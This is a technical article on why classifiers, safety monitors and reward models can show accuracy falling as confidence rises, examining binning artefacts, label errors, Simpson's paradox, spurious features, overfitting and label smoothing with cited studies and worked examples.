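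Bins usually either cover equal ranges of confidence or hold equal numbers of judgements. Suppose a monitor makes 1,000 judgements, 920 of them with a confidence above 0.9. Five bins of equal width between 0.5 and 1 would put those 920 in the top bin and leave about 20 in each of the others. A single error in a lower bin moves its accuracy by five points, so false dips are common there. The top bin could hide a fall in accuracy from 0.98 to 0.92.

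Five bins of equal count hold 200 judgements each, and at least four of them contain only confidences above 0.9. Their error bars are of similar size, and the plot shows more detail at high confidence, where a fall would matter most. But neighbouring bins may differ in confidence by only a thousandth, and a fall in accuracy between confidences of 0.998 and 0.999 may have little practical importance. Dimitriadis and colleagues found that reliability diagrams remain unstable with equal counts, typically because many cases share the same score at the border between two bins. The simplest check is to redraw the plot with different numbers of bins, as Tygert does throughout, and to put little trust in a fall that appears with ten bins but not with eight or twelve.

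Tygert's main proposal is a plot that needs no bins. It lists the judgements in order of confidence and adds up the differences between result and confidence:

D_k = (1/n) × Σ (C_j − P_j), summed over the k least confident judgements

C_j is 1 for a correct judgement and 0 for an error, and P_j is the confidence. In a plot of the sum against k/n, the slope over any stretch equals accuracy minus confidence, so a level stretch means good calibration and a downward slope means overconfidence. Bröcker (2020), in *Uniform reliability tests for forecasting systems with small lead time*, also builds tests on cumulative deviations, because a forecast value may occur too rarely to estimate how often the event follows it.

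A downward bend in this plot doesn't always mean that accuracy is falling, since accuracy may be rising more slowly than confidence. To look for falls, a researcher can subtract the overall accuracy, rather than the confidence, from each result. The slope then rises and falls with accuracy, so if accuracy never falls as confidence rises, the line never bends downwards, apart from noise.

Tygert warns that random walks often appear to drift, and draws a triangle at the origin to show the size of chance fluctuations. For 1,000 judgements at a confidence of 0.9, the triangle's height is about 0.0095. Overconfidence of ten points over 400 of these judgements lowers the line by 0.04, which is easy to see. Overconfidence of five points over 100 judgements lowers it by only 0.005, which could easily happen by chance. Dimitriadis and colleagues object that cumulative quantities are hard to interpret,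 so the cumulative plot is most useful as a check on a binned one.

### Randomly wrong labels flatten the curve but keep its order

Suppose annotators mark the wrong answer at random in a share e of cases, regardless of the model's confidence or whether it is right. A model with true accuracy a appears correct when it is right and the label is right, or when it is wrong and the label is wrong too. Its measured accuracy is therefore

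a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e = e + (1 − 2e)a

If e is below one half, the factor 1 − 2e is positive, so the errors shrink differences in accuracy but can't reverse them. With e = 0.1, true accuracies of 0.60, 0.72, 0.85 and 0.95 become 0.58, 0.676, 0.78 and 0.86.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a correction with the same factor for training language models directly on noisy preferences. The correction divides by 1 − 2e, so it is undefined at e = 0.5, when the labels are pure noise. According to the guide, e is between 0.05 and 0.2 for most real annotation.

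Uniform errors also make real falls harder to detect. With e = 0.1, a true fall in accuracy from 0.95 to 0.93 appears as a smaller fall, from 0.86 to 0.844, and detecting it takes about 7,700 judgements per bin instead of about 2,200.

Real label errors are probably not uniform. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) simulates annotators who make more mistakes when the items they compare are close in strength, and describes this as the more realistic kind of noise. It cannot create a fall either, provided that the model's confidence is also lower on the close cases. The measured accuracy can be rewritten as

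1/2 + (1 − 2e)(a − 1/2)

If e goes down as confidence goes up, and a starts above one half and never falls, both factors grow and so does their product.

Label errors can turn a rising accuracy curve into a falling one only if they are concentrated at high confidence, but it may not take many. Suppose true accuracy is 0.94 in a lower-confidence bin and 0.98 in the top bin, and 2% of the labels in the lower bin are wrong. Measured accuracy in the lower bin is then 0.922, and measured accuracy in the top bin is below that if more than 6% of its labels are wrong.

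### Many confident mistakes are mistakes in the labels

Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, studied four data sets for judging whether a text agrees with its source. They combined four language models, each with four prompts, and compared the ensemble's answers with the original labels. Where these differed, two experts decided which was right without seeing the label or the ensemble's answer. In one case, both the source and the text called Hillary Clinton the 2016 Democratic nominee. The original label was "inconsistent", but the ensemble gave "consistent" a probability of 0.98, and the experts agreed with the ensemble.

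The experts found that 6% to 21% of the labels in each sample were wrong. When the ensemble contradicted the label with more than 95% confidence, the label was wrong in more than two thirds of cases. Correcting the labels raised GPT-4's accuracy from 0.73 to 0.83. This figure may be slightly too high, because the experts re-examined only the disagreements and so could not find cases where the model and the label were both wrong.

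Wrong labels can make up a high share of a model's confident disagreements with the labels even if annotators make no more mistakes on those texts than on others. Suppose 5% of labels are wrong everywhere. Where the model is right 99% of the time, it disagrees with a wrong label in 4.95% of cases and with a correct label in 0.95%, so 84% of its disagreements are label errors. Where it is right 70% of the time, only 11% are. Nahum and colleagues' result therefore fits uniform label noise, which couldn't have caused accuracy to fall with confidence.

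In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) found similar disagreements in preference data. They trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF, a public set of comparisons from Anthropic, shuffling the data differently for each model. For every pair they averaged the ten margins, with a margin positive if the model scored the annotator's choice higher. The average was negative for about 25% of the training pairs, which means that on average the models scored the rejected response higher even though they had been trained on the annotator's label.

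In one example, a user asked how to study efficiently for a test. The annotator preferred "That's a tough one" to a response with practical advice. The average margin was −5.86, which, read literally, means 99.7% confidence that the annotator was wrong.

Wang and colleagues then asked GPT-4 to label a separate validation set and compared its choices with the original labels in groups of 500 pairs. Where the reward models contradicted the label most strongly, GPT-4 agreed with the label on 16.4% of pairs. Agreement was 54.4% where the average margin was near zero, and 95.6% where the models supported the label most strongly. If GPT-4 was usually right, most of the pairs that the reward models seemed to get confidently wrong were mislabelled.

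A training experiment also supports this. Wang and colleagues sorted the training pairs by average margin, split them into ten parts and trained a new reward model on each. Models trained on the parts with the most negative margins did worse than guessing on the validation set, and flipping the labels in two of these parts improved the resulting models.

GPT-4 and the reward models may share faults, which would weaken this evidence. If they all overrated long answers, for example, GPT-4 would agree with the reward models in just the cases where both were wrong. Flipping the labels would also help a model match the majority pattern in the data, even if that pattern was unsound.

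Estimates of label error vary widely with the method. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) used error-finding software on five preference data sets. The software flagged 39% of HH-RLHF, whereas Wang and colleagues' models disagreed with 25% of the labels. It flagged only 1.4% of the safety data set PKU-SafeRLHF. Pan and colleagues argue that error rates vary from item to item because annotators disagree more on complex or ambiguous prompts.

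Harmfulness labels have the same problem. *Unmasking and Improving Data Credibility* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from one data set in which a user asks how to hack Amazon for free books, and the assistant replies that there is no legal way to do it. The exchange was labelled "unsafe", so a monitor that confidently called it safe would be marked wrong. The paper's algorithm flagged an average of 6.16% of labels across eleven data sets.

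New annotators checked the algorithm's results on online comments labelled for toxicity. They judged 415 of 1,000 flagged labels wrong, and 189 of 1,000 unflagged ones. If they were right, about a fifth of all the labels were wrong, four times the share that the algorithm flagged. But toxicity is partly a matter of opinion, so some of these "errors" may only reflect a different standard.

### Wrong labels and spurious features look alike

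An apparent confident mistake can come from a wrong label, but it can also be a genuine error. In *Understanding out-of-distribution accuracies through quantifying difficulty of test samples*, Şimşek, Hall and Sagun (2022) trained ten image classifiers on small photographs in ten classes and looked at the pictures on which the group confidently disagreed with the label. Many of these pictures that were labelled as trucks showed cars. Other mistakes came from misleading cues. The classifiers mistook planes over the sea for ships, and dogs with pointy ears for cats.

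The classifiers disagreed little on either kind of mistake, so neither confidence nor a vote between models could separate the two. Şimşek and colleagues conclude that telling them apart requires manual inspection or an understanding of the context. The same limit applies to Wang and colleagues' ten reward models, because they shared training data and could have learned the same misleading cues.

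The best check on a falling accuracy curve is to have annotators relabel judgements from the top two confidence bins without seeing the model's answer or the old label. Suppose each bin holds 300 judgements, with 18 apparent errors in the lower bin and 24 in the top one, so that accuracy falls from 94% to 92%. If 6 of the 18 and 16 of the 24 are label errors, the corrected accuracies are 96% and 97.3%, and the fall disappears. The annotators should also relabel a random sample of the apparent successes, because checking only the apparent errors can never lower the measured accuracy.

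### Pooling two verdicts can reverse a trend

A monitor's overall accuracy can fall as confidence rises, even with perfect labels and unlimited data, and even when accuracy rises with confidence for each verdict it can give. The invented monitor below makes 1,000 judgements at a confidence of 0.70 and 1,000 at 0.95.

| Harm score | Verdict | Confidence | Harmful texts | Harmless texts | Accuracy of verdict | Share harmful |
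|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | safe | 0.95 | 4 | 196 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| 0.30 | safe | 0.70 | 90 | 810 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 0.70 | unsafe | 0.70 | 60 | 40 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0.95 | unsafe | 0.95 | 640 | 160 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

As confidence goes up, the accuracy of "unsafe" verdicts rises from 0.60 to 0.80 and that of "safe" verdicts from 0.90 to 0.98. But "unsafe" verdicts, which are less accurate at both levels, make up 10% of the judgements at the lower confidence and 80% at the higher one. Pooled accuracy therefore falls from 0.1 × 0.60 + 0.9 × 0.90 = 0.870 to 0.8 × 0.80 + 0.2 × 0.98 = 0.836. If the share of "unsafe" verdicts had stayed at 10%, pooled accuracy would have risen to 0.962. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox.

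The size of the fall depends on the mix of harmful and harmless texts in the test set. Suppose harmful texts become ten times rarer, while the monitor scores each kind of text as before. Pooled accuracy then drops from 0.94 to 0.62 as confidence rises. If harmless texts become ten times rarer instead, pooled accuracy climbs from 0.60 to 0.97. The monitor is the same in all three cases, so a fall in its pooled accuracy curve may reflect the mix of texts more than the monitor itself.

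The event probability curve avoids this problem because it uses the harm score instead of the confidence. This puts confident "safe" verdicts at one end and confident "unsafe" verdicts at the other, so no point on the curve mixes the two. In the table, the share of harmful texts rises from 0.02 to 0.10, then 0.60, then 0.80. It also rises in both altered test sets, because changing the base rate alone cannot make this curve fall.

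Reward models avoid this artefact if the two responses appear in random order, because "A is better" and "B is better" are then interchangeable. But pooling different kinds of prompt, such as mathematics and casual conversation, can also make accuracy fall with confidence in both reward models and safety monitors, and using an event probability curve doesn't prevent this. Drawing a separate curve for each kind of prompt can check for the problem, although it leaves fewer judgements in each bin.

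## Do spurious features make accuracy fall with confidence?

In some experiments, accuracy falls with confidence on the inputs where a spurious feature points to the wrong answer. But these inputs are usually a small minority, so accuracy over the whole test set can still rise with confidence.

### Five data sets with known spurious features

Doctors often treat fluid around the lungs by inserting a chest tube. An image classifier meant to find the fluid in X-rays can therefore learn to look for the tube instead. It then misses patients who have the fluid but no tube, and they may be the ones nobody has diagnosed yet. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) studied this case and four similar ones.

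They divided each data set into groups, one for each combination of correct label and spurious feature. The X-rays, for example, fall into four groups, depending on whether they show fluid and whether they show a medical device. The worst group is the one with the lowest accuracy when the model decides every case. The team trained standard neural networks for images and text to minimise average loss, without giving them information about the groups.

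| Data set | Task | Spurious feature | Typical worst group | Worst group's selective accuracy as the threshold rises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Is this person blond? | Gender | Blond men | Falls |
| Waterbirds | Waterbird or landbird? | Background | Waterbirds on land | Mixed |
| CheXpert-device | Is there fluid around the lung? | Medical device | Fluid but no device | Mixed |
| CivilComments | Is this comment toxic? | Mention of Christianity | Toxic comments that mention Christianity | Mixed |
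| MultiNLI | Does one sentence imply another, contradict it or do neither? | Negation words | "Neither", with a negation word | Rises slowly |

Overall selective accuracy rose on all five data sets. But on CelebA, the more confident the model was about a blond man's hair, the more likely it was to be wrong. "Mixed" means that the worst group's accuracy rose at some thresholds and fell at others. On MultiNLI, raising the threshold until the model decided only half of all cases raised the worst group's accuracy from 65% to 75% and the next-worst group's from 77% to 95%.

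Jones and colleagues found much the same pattern when they repeated the tests with a different measure of confidence, Monte Carlo dropout. This method runs the network several times with random parts switched off and treats stable answers as confident ones.

The worst groups barely affect the overall figures because they are so small. Blond men appear in 1,387 of CelebA's 162,770 training photographs, and waterbirds on land appear in 56 of the 4,795 in Waterbirds.

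### Why it matters whether a group is below 50%

Jones and colleagues explain these results with what they call the margin, which is the model's confidence, counted as positive when the model is right and negative when it is wrong. "Signed confidence" is a clearer name here, because a reward model's margin is the difference between two scores. That difference is twice the signed confidence if we always subtract the rejected response's score from the chosen one's.

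On this scale, confidence is half the log-odds of the model's verdict, so a confidence of 0 means a probability of 50%, 1 means 88% and 2 means 98%.

Let F(x) be the share of judgements with signed confidence below x, and f(x) the corresponding density. At a threshold t, the operator keeps a share 1 − F(t) of all judgements that are right and a share F(−t) that are wrong. Selective accuracy is therefore

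A(t) = (1 − F(t)) / (1 − F(t) + F(−t))

As the threshold t rises, the operator loses right judgements at the rate f(t)/(1 − F(t)) and wrong ones at the rate f(−t)/F(−t), each as a fraction of those of its kind that remain. Selective accuracy rises exactly when the rate for wrong judgements is higher.

The main proposition applies when the distribution of signed confidence is symmetric and "left-log-concave", which means that the logarithm of F is concave below the mean. f(x)/F(x) then never increases as x rises towards the mean. Bell curves have this property, and so does an equal mixture of two bell curves of the same width.

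If the centre of such a distribution is above zero, the wrong judgements lie far out in the left tail, where each increase in the threshold removes a large fraction of those that remain, so selective accuracy never falls. If the centre is below zero, the right judgements are in the tail, and selective accuracy never rises. The direction depends only on whether the model is right more than half the time. Accuracy on blond men in CelebA was below 50%, so selective accuracy fell for them, as the proposition predicts.

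Jones and colleagues proved that skew towards confident right answers can't undo a rise in accuracy with confidence, and that skew towards confident errors can't undo a fall. Their proposition doesn't cover a model that is mostly right but has a long tail of confident errors, which is the case that matters most for a warning sign. The worst groups in Waterbirds and CheXpert-device were like this, with accuracy above 50% and a longer tail towards confident errors.

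A fall within one of these groups is also weaker evidence of a fault than it seems, because the group is defined partly by the right label. Suppose a perfectly calibrated monitor gives 9,000 texts a 5% probability of harm, and 100 texts each probabilities of 40%, 60% and 95%. Among the harmful texts, its accuracy falls from 60% (60 of 100) at a confidence of 0.60 to 17% (95 of 545) at 0.95, because 450 of those 545 come from the 9,000 texts that it called safe. To attribute the fall to a spurious feature, a researcher should compare groups that share a label and differ only in the feature, such as blond men and blond women.

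### When errors in a minority bend the whole curve

Two invented mixtures show when a misleading cue affects the pooled results. In the first, the cue and the genuine evidence agree in 90% of cases, where signed confidence is normally distributed with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1. In the other 10%, the cue misleads, and the mean is −0.5 with the same standard deviation.

| Threshold | Share of judgements kept | Selective accuracy, all cases | Selective accuracy, minority |
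|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 91% | 31% |
| 1 | 80% | 96% | 18% |
| 2 | 46% | 98.5% | 8.5% |

As the confidence threshold rises, accuracy falls sharply in the minority group but rises overall. The model tends to be unsure about the minority, so a higher threshold removes most of those cases and cuts their share of the remaining judgements from 10% to 1.6%.

Jones and colleagues compare each model with a reference that keeps as many right and wrong judgements as the model does, but picks them without regard to group. In this mixture, at a threshold of 2, the minority's accuracy would rise to 75% under the reference, but it falls to 8.5% under the model. They proved that when two log-concave distributions differ only by a shift, as these two do, the worst group never does better than it would under the reference. Their real models also did worse than the reference on the worst groups.

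In the second mixture, the cue misleads in only 2% of cases but has a much stronger effect. The majority is the same as before, but the minority now has a mean of −4.

| Threshold | Share of judgements kept | Selective accuracy, all cases |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 96% |
| 1 | 85% | 97.5% |
| 2 | 51% | 96% |
| 3 | 17% | 90% |
| 4 | 3% | 69% |

This model makes fewer errors overall than the first, yet its selective accuracy falls steeply. The reason is the strength of the cue. Write a for the majority's mean, −b for the minority's mean and w for the majority's share. At high confidence c, nearly all right answers come from the majority and nearly all wrong ones from the minority, so the odds of being right are about

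w/(1 − w) × exp((a − b)c − (a² − b²)/2)

These odds grow with confidence if a is larger than b, and shrink if b is larger. The pooled curve therefore falls at high confidence only if the spurious cue produces more confidence than genuine evidence does. The size of the minority affects where a fall becomes visible, but not whether one occurs. Even if the minority made up half of the first mixture, selective accuracy would rise from 64% to 75% and then 88%.

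This rule assumes that both groups vary equally in confidence. If the minority's standard deviation in the first mixture were 2 instead of 1, some of its errors would have very high confidence. Accuracy would then reach 96% at a confidence of 2.5 but drop to 92% at 4 and 74% at 5. The worst group in Waterbirds varied more in confidence than the others, so this could happen in practice.

### Removing the fault may not change the pooled curve

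If accuracy falls with confidence because some groups have accuracy below 50%, raising those groups' accuracy should fix the problem. Jones and colleagues tried this with group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which minimises the loss of whichever group has the highest loss, rather than the average loss. The method needs group labels during training, which developers often don't have.

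With group DRO, the groups' accuracies became much more similar, and the worst group's selective accuracy now rose on all five data sets. A few other groups were exceptions, including two in MultiNLI whose accuracy fell at high thresholds, where less than 1% of their examples remained. The team inspected the 20 most confident examples from these two groups and found that 17 had wrong labels, so label error probably explains much of that fall.

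Reward models also have groups of examples on which their accuracy is below 50%. The benchmark RM-Bench pairs right and wrong responses, each written in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with formatting. The right response has the more elaborate style in easy pairs, the styles match in normal pairs, and the wrong response has the more elaborate style in hard pairs. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter reward model that was right on 87.6% of easy pairs, 70.6% of normal pairs and 42.4% of hard pairs.

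The problem also appears in other reward models. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BiasReducer*, tested five on hard pairs from RM-Bench and found accuracies of 45% to 60%. On a second set of style conflicts, which they built from users' votes between chatbots, accuracies ranged from 20% to 51%, with four of the five models below 50%.

Wang, Donoway and Murfet then reduced their model's reliance on style. They estimated how each training pair affected the model's loss on the easy, normal and hard pairs, then reweighted the training pairs and retrained the model. Accuracy rose to 56.6% on hard pairs and dropped to 73.6% on easy pairs. Overall accuracy changed little, from 66.9% to 66.4%.

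A rough calculation shows what this repair might do to selective accuracy. It assumes that signed confidence follows a bell curve on each of the three kinds of pair, with the same width for all three. The reported accuracies then determine the centre of each curve. The percentages below for thresholds 1 and 2 come from this calculation, not from measurements.

| Threshold, in standard deviations | Original model, all pairs | Original model, hard pairs | Retrained model, all pairs | Retrained model, hard pairs |
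|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67% | 42% | 66% | 57% |
| 1 | 78% | 36% | 78% | 62% |
| 2 | 87% | 29% | 88% | 69% |

After retraining, accuracy on hard pairs rises with confidence instead of falling. On all pairs together, the two models' results are almost the same, although the original model relies on style far more. A developer who looked only at these pooled results would have no reason to prefer the retrained model.

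### A cue that keeps working leaves no trace

Suppose a cue is right in 99% of the training cases where it appears, and the genuine evidence is right in 90% of the other cases. The usual training loss is lowest when the model is 99% confident in judgements based on the cue and 90% confident in the rest. If the cue is equally reliable in the test data, accuracy rises with confidence from 90% to 99%, and the model is perfectly calibrated. If the cue is right only 80% of the time there, accuracy falls from 90% to 80% as confidence rises.

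The model is the same in both cases, but the cue's reliability changes between training and testing in only one of them. Developers usually split one data set into training and test parts, so the cue is equally reliable in both parts. If the cue is right in every test case, it causes no errors, so no plot of errors against confidence can reveal it.

The same problem affects the choice between models. The *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) used validation data with the same spurious correlations as the training data. Picking the settings with the best validation accuracy produced models that did consistently poorly on minority groups.

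Bihani and Rayz (2025) provide some evidence from language models in *The Reliability Paradox*. They trained five models, including BERT and RoBERTa, on eight text classification tasks and counted how often a prediction relied on a "shortcut". They classed a prediction as relying on a shortcut if the three words that influenced it most were all among the 5% of words with the strongest statistical link to the predicted label.

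When the models sorted news stories by topic, 92% to 97% of their predictions relied on shortcuts, and all five models had an ECE of just 0.01. When they looked for hate speech in tweets, the share was almost the same, 92% to 95%, but the ECE was between 0.36 and 0.48. Bihani and Rayz explain that the shortcuts mostly led to right answers on the news task and more often to wrong ones on the hate speech task. Calibration therefore depended on whether the shortcuts worked in the test data, not on whether the models used them.

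However, Bihani and Rayz define shortcuts very broadly. They include the word "awesome" in a positive review, which is real evidence of a positive opinion. Some of the models' reliance on shortcuts may therefore be harmless, although one model did classify a story about American relations with "oil-rich" Venezuela as business instead of world news. Bihani and Rayz also conclude that better-calibrated models tend to rely more on shortcuts. Their results support this on a grammar task, where BERT had the highest share of shortcuts and the lowest ECE. But on a question-classification task, BERT had the highest share of shortcuts and by far the highest ECE.

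Testing a classifier on data from several sources can expose its reliance on a cue that testing on one source would miss. *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization* (Wald, Feder and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a classifier that assigns some patients a 90% probability of illness. In one hospital 85% of these patients are ill, and in another 95%. This suggests that the classifier relies on something whose meaning differs between the hospitals, such as marks that technicians put on X-rays. If each hospital supplied half of these patients, 90% of them would be ill overall, and the classifier would look perfectly calibrated.

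Wald and colleagues proved that a linear classifier must give every spurious feature zero weight if it is calibrated on more than twice as many sufficiently varied sources as there are spurious features. The proof assumes that the features follow bell curves within each class. Large neural networks don't meet these conditions, so the theorem is at most a guide for them. The theorem also concerns calibration, rather than whether accuracy falls with confidence. Accuracy could rise with confidence in both hospitals even though the two curves differ.

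### Reward models that learn how their data was collected

In *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (July 2026), Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova found spurious features of this kind in reward models. For each of two public sets of human preferences, PRISM and Community, they trained 25 small reward models on overlapping parts of the data, so that every comparison was in the training data of 20 models and new to the other five. They then compared the probabilities that the two groups gave to the human's choice.

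Several of the features the reward models had learned reflected how the researchers had built the data sets. Responses in PRISM came from 21 language models, and the reward models had learned to favour the style of some over others. In Community, the reward models had memorised the preferences of people from a second wave of recruitment. They also relied too much on simple cues such as length and compliance with the user's request. When people preferred the shorter answer, the reward models tended to get the comparison right only if they had trained on it.

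These faults probably wouldn't make accuracy fall with confidence on held-out comparisons from the same data set. The language models that the reward models favoured were largely the ones that people preferred too, so the cue points to the right answer on most of these comparisons. Verhoeven and colleagues also found that the reward models gave the human's choice a high probability on most comparisons, whether or not they had trained on them. Comparisons that the reward models got right only after training on them were rare.

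The cue misleads when people prefer a response from an unpopular language model, and the reward models that hadn't seen such comparisons in training did much worse on them. Accuracy might fall with confidence on these comparisons alone. Across all comparisons, it would fall only if the cue caused too many confident errors for the genuine evidence to outweigh, as in the second mixture.

The reward models were right on only 63% of held-out comparisons in PRISM and 69% in Community, but low accuracy doesn't indicate any particular fault, since people often disagree about which response is better. Verhoeven and colleagues warn that memorised features of a data set "can inflate RM evaluation metrics". They recommend testing reward models on responses from language models, or preferences from groups of users, that were absent from the training data. On such data the cue may stop working, and its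 errors could then appear in the curve.

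## Does overfitting make accuracy fall with confidence?

Overfitting can make a model too confident everywhere, or it can make the model rank its judgements wrongly, giving some errors more confidence than most right answers. Only the second problem can make accuracy fall as confidence rises. Researchers have often found inflated confidence in overfitted networks, but there is much less evidence that overfitting causes wrong rankings.

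### Why training keeps raising confidence

The log loss on one training pair is log(1 + exp(−m)), where m is the margin, which is positive when the model agrees with the label. Doubling every margin lowers the loss on each pair the model gets right. Once a network gets nearly all its training examples right, training can therefore keep lowering the loss by raising confidence, without changing any verdict.

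Suppose a reward model has margins of 1, 2 and 3 equally often, on both training pairs and new pairs. It gets every training pair right, but only 73%, 88% and 95% of the new pairs at the three margins, so it is perfectly calibrated on new pairs. Doubling the margins cuts the average training loss from 0.16 to 0.05 but raises the average loss on new pairs from 0.38 to 0.48. Its confidences on new pairs rise to 88%, 98% and 99.8%, while its accuracies stay at 73%, 88% and 95%, so accuracy still rises with confidence.

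*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* described this effect in 2017, using a 110-layer network trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. Late in training, the network's log loss on test images got worse while its test error improved from 29% to 27%, so overfitting had harmed its probabilities but not its classifications. *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss* (2020) tracked the training images. By epoch 300 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), its network classified all of them correctly, but it moved more of them into the highest confidence bin over the next 50 epochs.

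### Even severe overfitting can leave the curve rising

Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Early Stopping*, analysed a simple case: a linear classifier for two equally common classes whose features follow bell curves of the same shape. Two numbers describe this classifier completely. Its "expertise level" a measures how close its weights are to the best direction, and its "confidence level" c measures how large the weights are. When the classifier assigns log-odds of L to its prediction, the true log-odds that the prediction is right are aL/c, so the classifier is calibrated if a equals c.

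Overfitting can lower a and raise c. With a = 2 and c = 2, the classifier is calibrated and makes 16% errors. With a = 1.5 and c = 6, it makes 23% errors and is badly overconfident. It is right 68% of the time when it is 95% confident, and 82% of the time when it is 99.8% confident. But aL/c grows with L whenever a is positive, so accuracy still rises with confidence. In this model, overfitting can make accuracy rise more slowly with confidence, but can't make it fall unless the classifier becomes worse than guessing.

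### How memorisation could bend the curve

For accuracy to fall with confidence, training must raise confidence most where the model is least reliable. Wrong labels could cause this. The gradient of log loss with respect to the margin m has size 1 − σ(m), which is close to 0 when the model confidently agrees with the label and close to 1 when it confidently disagrees. Late in training, most of the gradient therefore comes from examples where the model still disagrees with the label, including mislabelled ones. A large network can fit these by learning incidental details, and may then misjudge new inputs that share them.

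Rare patterns are another possible cause. If people preferred the response with the pattern in all of the few training pairs that contain it, or in none of them, training keeps widening the margin. Suppose there are three such pairs, and people prefer responses with the pattern 60% of the time. The chance that all three pairs show the same preference is 0.6³ + 0.4³, or 28%. In 23% of those cases, it is the opposite of what most people prefer, so a model that learns it is right on only about 55% of new pairs on average. For a common pattern that people prefer 90% of the time, the pairs with the opposite preference keep the margin near 2.2, unless the network memorises them too. With enough training, the margin for the rare pattern can exceed the margin for the common one, even though the model is less accurate on the rare pattern.

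The curve would fall only if many rare patterns landed in the confidence bin above the common pattern. Suppose judgements in that bin are right 55% of the time on rare patterns and 98% of the time when they are well supported. Accuracy in the bin then drops below 90% only if rare patterns make up more than about 19% of it.

Accuracy might also fall in the middle of the confidence range instead of at the top. In a simplified model with one weight per pattern and plain gradient descent, the margin of a unanimous pattern grows roughly with the natural logarithm of the product of its number of training pairs and training length. The margin of a pattern with 3,000 unanimous pairs therefore stays about 6.9 above that of a pattern with three. Real networks share features between patterns, so this is only a rough guide.

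Two results from earlier sections suggest that some reward models memorise little. Verhoeven and colleagues found few comparisons that their models got right only after training on them. Wang and colleagues' ten models still contradicted, on average, about a quarter of their training labels.

### What happens to the order during training

Berta and colleagues split the loss of image classifiers into calibration error and refinement error, the loss that remains after the best possible recalibration. After each epoch, they estimated refinement error as the loss left after recalibrating with temperature scaling. The two errors reached their lowest points at different epochs. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes, refinement error was still falling after calibration error had begun to rise. Choosing the epoch with the lowest refinement error and then recalibrating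 usually gave a lower test loss than choosing the epoch with the lowest ordinary loss. However, refinement error is an average over all judgements, so it could fall even if the order got worse among the most confident ones.

In other experiments, the order did get worse. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) call this "reliable overfitting" in *Revisiting Confidence Estimation*, and report it for several models and data sets. They measured order by the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which here is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen error. In an earlier version of the work, *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction* (2023), a 110-layer network's AUROC fell in the last phases of training while its test accuracy kept rising.

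AUROC can drop while accuracy still rises with confidence. Suppose a classifier makes 160 judgements with low confidence, 100 of them right, and 840 with high confidence, 800 of them right. Further training corrects 50 of the low-confidence errors and changes nothing else. Overall accuracy rises from 90% to 95%, but AUROC drops from 0.74 to 0.52, because 40 of the 50 remaining errors are high-confidence ones. Accuracy is still higher at high confidence (95%) than at low confidence (94%).

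*Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers* (2018) examined the 5,000 CIFAR-100 images on which a network was most confident. During training, the order of these images by confidence improved at first and then began to deteriorate. The paper proposes taking the confidence for such images from versions of the network saved earlier in training. The deterioration is the most direct evidence that long training can harm the order at high confidence, where a fall in accuracy would matter most. But the measure was again an average over many thresholds, which can worsen even if accuracy never falls as confidence rises.

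*Certainty-Validity* (Anderson, 2026) directly tracked the accuracy of a film-review classifier's confident judgements. Their accuracy fell from 89.9% to 87.9% between the first two epochs, while overall accuracy rose from 82.1% to 82.7%. Confident judgements were still more accurate than the rest, so accuracy did not fall with confidence here either. The result is also weak evidence about ordinary networks, because it compares just two epochs of one unusual architecture.

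### Label smoothing damages the order

Some training choices meant to reduce overfitting can themselves make confidence worse at ranking correct answers above wrong ones. Label smoothing lowers the target for the labelled class from 100% and spreads the difference over all the classes. In *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*, Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024) trained otherwise identical networks with different amounts of smoothing. They tested the networks on ImageNet, a large set of photographs in 1,000 classes, and on labelling the parts of street scenes.

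Smoothing often improved overall accuracy slightly but made selective accuracy worse at high thresholds. If an operator allowed an error rate of only 1% on ImageNet, the smoothed networks could decide almost no cases.

The explanation lies in how smoothing changes the training gradient. Let α be the amount of smoothing, K the number of classes and P the true probability that the network's verdict is right. Compared with ordinary training, smoothing adds a downward push on the verdict's logit of

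α(P − 1/K)

With α = 0.1 and 1,000 classes, the push is about 0.099 when P is 0.99 but only 0.050 when P is 0.5. Training therefore lowers the logits of reliable verdicts more than those of doubtful ones, which weakens the link between confidence and accuracy.

The damage was larger on unfamiliar inputs. Xia and colleagues mixed the ImageNet photographs with sketches of the same kinds of objects, then counted errors among the 9,088 predictions in the top 10% by confidence.

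| Amount of smoothing | Errors on photographs | Errors on sketches | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94 | 74 | 1.8% |
| 0.1 | 174 | 296 | 5.2% |
| 0.2 | 225 | 549 | 8.5% |
| 0.3 | 258 | 647 | 10.0% |

These figures compare different networks at one level of selection, so they show that smoothing weakens the order, but not that accuracy fell with confidence within any one network. The effect also appeared in a small test on film reviews with only two classes, where the smoothed network made fewer errors overall than the unsmoothed one but more among its most confident verdicts.

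### A fall that disappeared without retraining

Cattelan and Silva (2023), in *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator*, do report a case where accuracy falls as confidence rises. They tested 84 pretrained ImageNet classifiers, using the highest class probability as the confidence. For EfficientNet-V2-XL, a very accurate classifier, the error rate among predictions above the confidence threshold never dropped below 5%, and at strict thresholds it rose with the threshold. Accuracy must therefore fall somewhere near the top of the confidence range.

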